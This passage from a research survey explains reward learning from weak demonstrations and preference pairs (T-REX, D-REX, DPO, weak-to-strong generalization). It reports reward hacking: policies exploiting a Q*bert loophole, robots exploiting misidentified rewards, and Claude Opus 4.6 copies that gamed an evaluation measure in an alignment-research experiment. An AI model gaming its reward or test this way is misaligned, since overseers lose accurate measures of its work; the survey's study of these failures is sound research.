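| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The constant reward beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. Its score in Q\*bert suggests that T-REX's well-known result there also came largely from staying alive. Brown and colleagues describe the D-REX policy in that game as exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for the method, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. The constant reward therefore taught the policy nothing useful, but D-REX still beat the demonstrations.

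Even D-REX policies sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. To prevent this, the researchers added four recordings of inactivity for each Atari game and ranked them last. It is reasonable to assume that doing nothing is worse than playing badly, but the researchers had to notice the problem and add that comparison to fix it.

Later work confirmed that a policy can learn to beat its demonstrator, but found the noise rankings unreliable. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three levels, its training places the middle run's total reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. In ten games and robot tasks, they found that performance falls along an S-shaped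 curve as noise increases, and that the curve's position and steepness depend on the task. Their method estimates this curve using a rough first reward, then trains a second reward to match it.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the D-REX reward had an average correlation with the true reward of 0.85 on HalfCheetah, 0.62 on Ant and −0.02 on Hopper. The new method reached at least 0.94 on all three. Policies trained with either method beat the best demonstration on every robot. On Ant, the best demonstration scored 1,202, compared with 2,185 for D-REX and 3,944 for the new method. As before, the researchers used the gold score to choose which learned rewards to train on. They also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm hit the ball over the net on 75% of attempts, and those returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

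In a longer task, a simulated game of capture the flag, *SPLASH!* (2025) found the D-REX reward too noisy to show clearly whether a team's position was improving or worsening. A modified method tracked progress better and gave accurate predictions for runs better than those in its training data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that in complex tasks, adding more noise may not steadily worsen performance, which would make some of the automatic comparisons wrong.

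### A guarantee that assumes accuracy everywhere

The D-REX paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. The learned reward must be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The trained policy is then certain to do better than the average demonstration if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2m / (1 − γ)

- J is the expected return under the true reward, with discount γ. The left side is therefore the amount by which the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy.
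- m is the largest error in the learned reward in any state.
- d measures how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave. For each feature, one adds up how much of it each policy encounters, with the same discounting, and d is the largest difference for any feature.

The left side of the condition matters because a bad demonstrator is easier to beat. Errors in the reward accumulate over time. With a discount of 0.99, the last term is 200m, so an error of 0.01 per state can reduce the return by up to 2 units, because the learned reward may underestimate the best policy's return by 1 unit and overestimate the trained policy's by 1. If the trained policy is the best possible one for the learned reward, only these two errors can make it fall short, and the condition doesn't need d.

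If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is small. But m covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right in every demonstrated state, the best of which has a reward of 0.6 per step, but is 0.7 in an unseen state whose true reward is 0. A policy that reaches the unseen state and stays there gets a learned return of about 70 and a true return of about 0, when it could have had a true return of 60.

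It would be enough for the errors to be small in the states that the best policy and the trained policy visit. This is still hard to achieve, because a policy much better than the demonstrator will often reach states that the demonstrator never did. The theorem shows that a reward that is accurate outside the training range will produce a good policy, but not that a learned reward will be accurate there. One way to relax this requirement is to apply the learned reward only to recorded behaviour. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranked subset of recordings, uses it to label a whole dataset and trains a policy on the labelled data.

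### Accurate rewards that produced bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show that reward learning can go badly wrong even when the comparisons include excellent behaviour. They trained expert policies on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of the experts' actions with random ones. This produced 324 runs and 52,326 comparisons for each task, all labelled correctly using the true reward. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between other runs, then trained a new policy to maximise it.

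The table compares these policies with policies trained on the true reward, which come second in each pair of figures.

| Simulated task | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

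The new policies earned far more of the learned reward than the good policies did, so the fault lay in the learned rewards rather than in reinforcement learning. These rewards were wrong in situations that the test comparisons did not cover. In the feeding task, nearly all runs had approached the patient from the front. The preference model learned to reward a lower signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement had been associated with slightly higher rewards in training. The robot folded its arm and spun it at speeds far outside the training range, where this slight trend produced a large reward.

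A reward model can rely on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, which Tien and colleagues call causal confusion. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in a reaching task. It didn't help in a feeding task, because the distance to the mouth matters there and the model had learned to use it incorrectly. Labelling mistakes made the policies worse while test accuracy stayed high. One learned reward with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

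Two remedies also failed. A penalty for moving away from the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. Over 50 rounds, the researchers then collected runs from the latest policy, labelled new comparisons and continued training. The policy still performed poorly, although they describe this test as preliminary, and another schedule might have worked better.

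Choosing comparisons more carefully can help a preference model avoid learning from misleading clues. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small navigation tasks with such clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that goes still when the agent stops. Recorded runs usually stop at the goal, so a preference model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Their method selects the comparisons predicted to reveal most about the reward and sorts the runs into a single ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. In a task that required finding the right door, it made almost no difference (1.58 against 1.67).

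### Why extrapolation worked where it did

The tasks and the data helped T-REX and D-REX succeed a good deal. The demonstrations mostly came from one learner as it improved, so the changes from its worst attempts to its less bad ones often pointed towards good play. The test of the rewards was also favourable, because the better runs in the D-REX experiments came from the same kind of program after longer training on the true reward. Ranking those runs correctly is easier than scoring states reliably when a policy searches for any state with a high learned reward. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, learned rewards with high test accuracy still produced bad policies.

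The network also scores a game by adding up its scores for individual moments. A Breakout game worth 221 points is mostly a longer series of the same small successes as a game worth 32. If the network scores those moments correctly, its totals can be accurate even for games far better than any in the demonstrations. A preference model that gives one score to a whole essay lacks this advantage, because it can't score an excellent essay by adding up scores for its parts.

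Some true rewards are also simple. Tien and colleagues found less causal confusion on HalfCheetah, except with their smallest dataset. They attribute the reduction to a true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the preference model receives as an input. A network that extrapolates linearly beyond its data suits such a reward very well.

Progress was usually visible too. Bricks disappear in Breakout and aliens disappear in Space Invaders, so a network can estimate progress from the screen without being given the score. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the preference model's input in one version of the feeding task, the trained policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that input, so the missing information was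 needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

Recent work on robots relies less on extrapolating to better behaviour. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on more than a million recordings that include both expert successes and failures. They measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts on robots and scenes outside the training data, using a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Training only on estimates of progress gave a score of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward improved a real robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. The model had to recognise success in unfamiliar settings, but it had seen plenty of successful behaviour during training.

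## Improving language models with pairs of weak responses

T-REX and D-REX learn a reward from weak play and then train a policy to maximise it. For language models, developers often combine these steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. Researchers have since found that comparisons between poor responses can improve a model that already writes better ones. This looks like successful extrapolation, though something else may explain part of the gain.

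### How DPO differs from imitation

DPO starts from the quantity that reinforcement learning usually maximises, score − λ × KL divergence. Whatever the scores are, the best policy for this objective takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. One can therefore work backwards from any policy to the score gaps that would make it the best one. For two responses A and B to the same request, the gap is

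Δ = λ × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

where π(A) is the policy's probability of writing A and π₀(A) is the reference policy's. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. The policy then serves as its own preference model, in which a response's score depends on how much likelier training has made it.

Before training, the two policies are the same, so every gap is zero. With λ at 0.1, a predicted agreement of 73% requires training to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. The change per word is small, because a 200-word response gains that much if each word becomes about 5% more likely.

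Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred response and trains the model to imitate it, which tends to make the model worse if it already writes better responses. DPO learns from the differences between the preferred and rejected responses. If both open with the same clumsy sentence, that sentence adds the same amount to both logarithms and cancels out, whereas supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to write it.

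Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared the two methods on a public preference dataset. They removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B, then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining data. Imitating the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

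### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues propose that the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even when both responses are weak. Their hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, each with a better response preferred to a worse one, that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute utility:** the preferred response is no better than the model can already write, so imitating it hurts or at best does not help.
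- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair makes the model better than the preferred response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Examples can confirm it, but they do not show that any particular set of weak pairs will work.

The main experiment starts from an intermediate 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had finished its training with responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and had paid about $10,000 for a stronger model, GPT-4o, to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the requests but had the same two small models answer each one, and labelled the larger model's response as better instead of using a judge.

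| Training pairs | Average of the preferred model | Average of the rejected model | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | much stronger models | mixed | 63.0 |

The weak pairs therefore did as well as the expensive data. The lead of 0.4 points means little, since 63.4 was the best of five runs after a search over training settings (Tülu 3's developers also picked their best run). When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average of 62.9.

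Results differed widely between subjects. The 3B Qwen model scored about the same as the student overall but twice as high on a mathematics benchmark, with 63.1 against 31.2. Training raised the student to 42.6 on that benchmark, still well below the model that wrote the preferred responses. More than a third of the total improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following scored by a language-model judge, where the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1. On seven of the 11 benchmarks, the student finished above both its own starting score and the 3B model's. One of the clearest cases is the Llama pair on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 and the two Llama models scored 75.7 and 44.4.

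Training on any pairs might have helped, whichever response was preferred. To test this, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B version, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. Which response was preferred therefore mattered, but these changes are much smaller than the six-point gain in the main experiment, which had no reversed-order control.

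### From three headings to eighty-one

In a simpler experiment on what a model can learn from pairs of weak responses, Geng and colleagues counted the bold headings in each response and treated a higher count as better. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings when asked to include some. The researchers trained it on about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
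|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

No training response in the 3-over-2 experiment had more than three headings, yet training raised the model's own count from about six to 81. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the model put nearly every word in bold. In the two controls, as the hypothesis predicts, training on reversed pairs removed most of the headings and training on equal pairs changed almost nothing.

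A response with 81 headings is a great success by the experiment's measure, but it is useless to a reader who wants a clear answer. That reader might still prefer three headings to two, and would then have supplied exactly the same comparisons, as with the score that peaks at five pages. The model could therefore learn from the comparisons to add headings, but not when to stop.

If the response with more headings always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it doesn't set a stopping point either. In practice, the model stops where the developer ends training. Imitation can overshoot too, as the jump to 24.6 shows, but its loss at least has a target, which is reproducing the training responses.

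In the benchmark experiments, as with T-REX, the researchers could use test results to choose among training runs. Choosing this way is impossible for behaviour that nobody can score.

### Larger gaps and harmful pairs

If the difference in quality causes the improvement, larger differences should help more. Geng and colleagues tested this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same pattern.

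Preferred responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains. But once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. With imitation, the student improved only when it copied stronger models, and the strongest models gave the largest gains.

Two of the 21 pairings made the student worse, although the preferred responses were better than the rejected ones. Both pairings used the 72B model for the preferred responses and either the 32B or the 14B model for the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response. DPO allows this because it rewards only a wider gap between the two likelihoods, which can come from the rejected response's likelihood falling more than the preferred one's. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned to avoid good behaviour because even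 the rejected responses were much better than its own.

A pair can also teach the student an unwanted difference. After training on the best Qwen pair, the student's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5, almost entirely because it became easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is itself easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B, so the preferred responses came from the model that was worse in this respect. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pair also lowered the student's resistance, from 90.1 to 82.0, even though Llama 3B is harder to trick than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it too.

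In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another trade-off in models that search for information. Before training, their student model checked what it found in 57% of cases. Training on pairs from the Search-R1 family of search models raised its average score but cut this checking to 5%. Training on pairs from another family, ZeroSearch, lowered the student's score on one search benchmark by 1.3 points.

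### How two poor teachers can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about why weak pairs can work. It concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total is positive. The true labels come from an ideal set of weights. With the random inputs the theorem assumes, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones:

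accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Suppose the student is 80% accurate (an angle of 36°) and two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate (54° and 72°). Both teachers label each input, and training makes the student favour the better teacher's label over the worse teacher's. The student's weights change only when the teachers disagree, and the average change is in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's.

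This difference points partly in the ideal direction. If all weights have length 1, the better teacher's weights extend 0.59 in that direction and the worse teacher's 0.31, so the difference extends 0.28. This value would be positive even if both teachers were worse than chance, as long as the preferred one was less bad. But the difference also contains both teachers' errors, which lie in irrelevant directions and have a combined length of about 1.25 here. The student therefore moves more than four times as far in irrelevant directions as in the ideal one.

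High dimension, meaning a large number of weights, limits the harm from these errors. As in the earlier example with 100 features, almost all random directions are close to perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely point along the student's own. By Pythagoras' theorem, a small perpendicular step adds very little to the length of an existing error. Doubling the step doubles the useful movement but quadruples the harm, so small steps help and large ones hurt. Geng and colleagues prove that training can improve the student if

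(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

where a₁, a₂ and a₀ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points along the student's own error. With the accuracies above, they show that at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers satisfy this once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

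The same geometry shows how soon training has to stop. The table assumes that the student's weight vector starts with length 1 and that there are enough dimensions for all the errors to be exactly perpendicular.

| Multiple of the teachers' difference added to the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 71.2% |
| No limit | 57.0% |

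The best possible gain is 0.2 percentage points, and it disappears if the student trains for twice as long. With unlimited training, the student becomes worse than either teacher. The theorem therefore explains how weak pairs can help, but not how they can produce a gain as large as six points.

More pairs of teachers would help considerably if their errors were unrelated, because the errors would partly cancel while the useful parts added up. In the example, averaging ten such pairs allows an accuracy of 81.7%, and averaging 100 allows 88.4%. Sun and colleagues tried something similar with real models. They trained one student separately on pairs from three families, then combined the changes to its parameters. The student started at 72.5 on reasoning benchmarks, and training on each pair alone raised its score to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. A plain average of the changes gave 76.5, less than the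 best pair, while a more elaborate merging method gave 79.3. Training on all three datasets at once gave only 74.9, so the method of combining pairs matters as well as their number.

### Errors that teachers and students share

The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's, but language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong on its test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

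Shared errors do not always prevent learning. If both teachers share an error equally with the student, it cancels out when one teacher's weights are subtracted from the other's, and it has no effect on the student. Training can hurt the student when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. In the worked example, if the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, training hurts from the first step when the cosine between the better teacher's error and the student's exceeds 0.25.

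Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. This pattern is dangerous because a capable student would then tend to share more mistakes with the 3B model than with the 1.5B model. The evidence is indirect, however, because they measured agreement on multiple-choice questions rather than the overlap in the theorem, and part of that agreement may arise only because some wrong options are tempting.

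A pair of models can also differ consistently in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one such feature predicts which response carries the preferred label. If the larger model's responses have the feature with probability p₁ and the smaller model's with probability p₂, then guessing from the feature alone is right with probability

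1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%, a student can pick the preferred response 70% of the time just by looking for bullet points. More data from the same two models will not remove this clue. When many models write the responses and a judge picks the winners, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the clue is much weaker.

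The clues in real data can be very strong. In pairs of responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time. Curci and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could identify preferred responses to GSM8K problems from formatting alone, without length. It ranked a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

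Curci and colleagues found that single pairs of models worked much worse than Geng and colleagues had reported. Data from many models, ranked by a judge, raised a 1B model's average score by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet students trained on single pairs learned to tell preferred from rejected responses more accurately, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise each model's style. When the data came from nine models without a judge, three of four students improved more than with single pairs, but less than with the judged data.

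The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Geng and colleagues matched judged data with a single Qwen pair on two students, while the failures that Curci and colleagues reported involved other students and mostly other pairs. Weak pairs can work as well as judged data, but a developer cannot assume that a given pair will. Labels based on size are also noisy. Sun and colleagues found that when exactly one of two responses to a GSM8K problem was correct, the larger model had written it only about 66% of the time. The theorem still holds when some labels are wrong in this way, as long as the larger model is right more often, but it doesn't protect against a consistent difference in style.

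### Gains from preferring the wrong answer

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student learns from the correctness of answers. They collected Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs, in which the preferred and rejected solutions were each either correct or incorrect.

The student started at 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks, and all four kinds of pairs raised its score to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even those that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, and preferring one incorrect solution to another worked worst. On science and other technical questions, the four results differed by at most 0.6 points, and scores were slightly higher when the rejected solution was incorrect.

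Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information is in the quality of the reasoning. In a separate experiment, they had a language model rate solutions on five qualities and trained on the pairs whose ratings differed most. A thousand such pairs raised scores on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points, and 5,000 did about as well as the full set of 16,500. Choosing pairs by how well each step followed from the one before worked most reliably.

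This explanation fits the reversed pairs poorly. Correct solutions usually contain better reasoning than incorrect ones, so a student that learned to prefer the incorrect ones should have picked up worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the researchers saving several versions of the student during training and reporting the best-performing one, which tends to raise a score even if training does nothing useful. The researchers did not report a control with randomly assigned preferences, which would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to the preferences. The pairs were also not especially weak, since Nemotron-4B averaged 70.5% on the mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as the student.

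Another experiment in the same work better tests weak pairs. The student learned to prefer solutions from the model s1-7B over those from s1-3B. On one hard mathematics competition, s1-7B scored 18.5% and the student scored 61.0%. Imitating s1-7B made the student worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

### New preferences or existing abilities

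A student model can improve without learning anything new about quality. It may already be able to solve a problem but often get it wrong by answering too quickly, and training may just make it use that ability more often. Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the preferred response reasoned step by step and the rejected one gave only the answer. A student that learned to reason step by step from these pairs would get more problems right without learning any more mathematics.

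Several results fit this account. A thousand comparisons can plausibly change a student's habits but are unlikely to teach it much mathematics. Using a far stronger model's responses as the preferred ones added little, which suggests that the student's own abilities were the limit. The gains from reversed pairs are easiest to explain if the student benefits from practice on mathematics solutions regardless of which one is labeled as preferred.

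But the students also learned from the order of the responses. Reversing it made the number of headings fall instead of rise, and turned Llama 3.1 8B's gain into a loss. The benchmark gains therefore probably combine learned preferences with existing abilities, in unknown proportions. Letting the student try each problem many times before training could separate the two. If in those attempts it already solved most of the problems that it later got right on the first try, training mainly made good answers more frequent. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such a test.

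If training mostly brings out the student's existing abilities, it may never have required the preference model to rank responses that are better than any the student could write. A higher benchmark score would then be weak evidence that the model's learned scores for such responses are accurate.

### Students far ahead of their teachers

These experiments do not test behaviour far above the student's starting level, or above all available supervision. The student in the main experiment improved by six points, to a level that other models had already passed. Before training on the weak pairs, it had already received strong supervision from responses written by people and by GPT-4o. Researchers could measure its progress because most of the benchmarks had known answers. Related research on supervising strong models with weaker ones deals more directly with tasks beyond the supervisor's ability.

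The theorem suggests that weak pairs help less as the student improves. The useful part of the condition contains the factor 1 − a₀², which shrinks towards zero as the student approaches the truth, while the teachers' errors do not shrink. In the worked example, teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% could add up to 0.2 percentage points to a student that was 80% accurate, but at most 0.003 percentage points to one that was 95% accurate.

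## Harder tasks and judges who cannot see every flaw

When behaviour goes far beyond the available supervision, a preference model faces two separate problems. First, the task may be harder than any the judges labelled, as when a model trained on judgements of school algebra has to score a research proof. Even if every label is correct, the model still has to apply what it learned from them to the harder task. Second, the behaviour may be too good or too opaque for the judge to tell which of two responses is better, so the judge may choose the wrong one. More comparisons from the same judge would only repeat the mistake.

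### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers call success at the harder task easy-to-hard generalisation. Mathematics suits experiments on it because researchers can hide the answers to hard problems during training, then use them to check the results. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained scorers only on levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5. The scorers learned from labels marking steps or final answers as correct or incorrect, not from comparisons.

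In their simplest test, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a vote among them decided the final answer. A majority vote picks the most common answer, while a weighted vote gives more weight to solutions with higher scores. Weighting by score consistently improved the results, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of a mixed test set correctly. Keeping only the highest-scoring solution worked less well. Sun, Yu and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, which would make sense, since in a vote the other solutions can outvote one whose score is far too high.

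Scorers for computer programs gave similar results. A scorer trained on introductory exercises picked the highest-scoring of 16 programs for each problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved in full from 3.3% to 10.7%, and of competition problems from 0% to 3%.

The researchers also used the scorers for reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics test set for 7-billion-parameter models.

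| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with checked answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the scorer as well | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Overall accuracy of 34.0% beat the best earlier result from reinforcement learning, 33.0%, even though the earlier model had learned from all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. The 1.1-point gain on hard problems is about three of the roughly 260 in the test set. With training solutions from another source, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems. An iterated version of DPO did worse on hard problems when its training included them (10.7%) than when it didn't (16.0%). The scorers were clearly useful for choosing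 between solutions to hard problems, but there is much less evidence that they were a good target for training.

Scoring step by step probably helped. Many of the steps in a hard solution could appear in an easy one, so a scorer can judge them separately, much as the T-REX network scored a long game by adding up its scores for familiar moments. But the scorer is still more likely to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will judge every step correctly in 77% of five-step solutions but only 46% of 15-step solutions.

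Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much better a model would do if it had correct labels for hard questions too. They calculated

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where all three terms are accuracies on hard questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, on questions that ranged from primary-school science to university mathematics. Some of the models saw only eight or ten worked examples in their prompt. Another method resembled a preference model more closely. It trained a single linear layer, on 160 questions, to score each possible answer from the language model's internal representation of it.

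The share fell when the gap in difficulty was large. For university science questions, examples from American eighth grade (about age 13) recovered 74%, and examples from third grade (about age 8) recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues could use only questions that people had already answered reliably, and they could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test questions.

Both studies are from 2024, and later results are mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each dataset into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made a model worse at distant ones. Human measures of difficulty often correlated only weakly with these rankings. In MATH,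 for example, the correlation between a problem's number of reasoning steps and its difficulty for the models was −0.08. In some of the earlier successes, the training and test questions may therefore have been similarly difficult for the models, although Hase and colleagues did find lower accuracy on questions that people considered harder.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also reports that models trained on easier problems "fail to generalize upward". In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), however, training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain imitation. All three of these later studies trained the model that answers the questions, so they don't test Sun, Yu and colleagues' argument that scorers generalize to hard problems better than the models that write the answers.

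### Weaker models as stand-ins for human judges

To study judges who get hard cases wrong, researchers need cases where someone else knows the right answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a weak language model and used a stronger one as the student. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the strong model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The result is the performance gap recovered:

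gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% with an extra loss that encouraged confident predictions. Burns and colleagues described the results for preference modelling, on comparisons from ChatGPT's training, as particularly poor, and none of their methods came close to recovering the whole gap. According to *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which follows their account closely, the share recovered was rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

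Progress on at least one version of the problem has been fast since 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. But the copies could keep improving their measured result by submitting ideas to an evaluation server. Measuring the result requires correct labels, which nobody would have for responses too good to judge. Anthropic's technical account mentions that some attempts gamed the measure in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

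### When the data change as well

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak model labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when the data is unfamiliar. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then used it to label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the strong student trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak model. Weak models also differed more from one another on unfamiliar data, so Jeon and colleagues gave the student several weak models as teachers and trained it to rely on some more than others. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, even though the researchers didn't specify which that was. In a test where the teachers had learned from comparisons about helpfulness and labelled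 comparisons about harmlessness, the method beat the best alternative by 33%.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied preference models directly. They trained a weak model on part of a preference dataset, then trained a stronger student on the weak model's labels for more of that dataset. They tested both models, without further training, on other datasets of the same broad kind, such as helpfulness. They suspected that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations towards peculiarities of the training dataset and away from more general features learned in pretraining.

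Their method, ANCHOR, limits this drift. It keeps an unchanged copy of the pretrained model and compares the two models' internal representations of each response. The quantity to minimise is

preference loss + λ × average squared difference between representations

where λ sets the strength of the limit. Of the three values they tried, the smallest worked best, which suggests that the student needs some freedom to change. The table shows how far the student's accuracy exceeded its teacher's in two of the twelve training settings.

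| Student, trained on HelpSteer3 | Tested on | Ordinary training | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| | UltraFeedback | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.3 |
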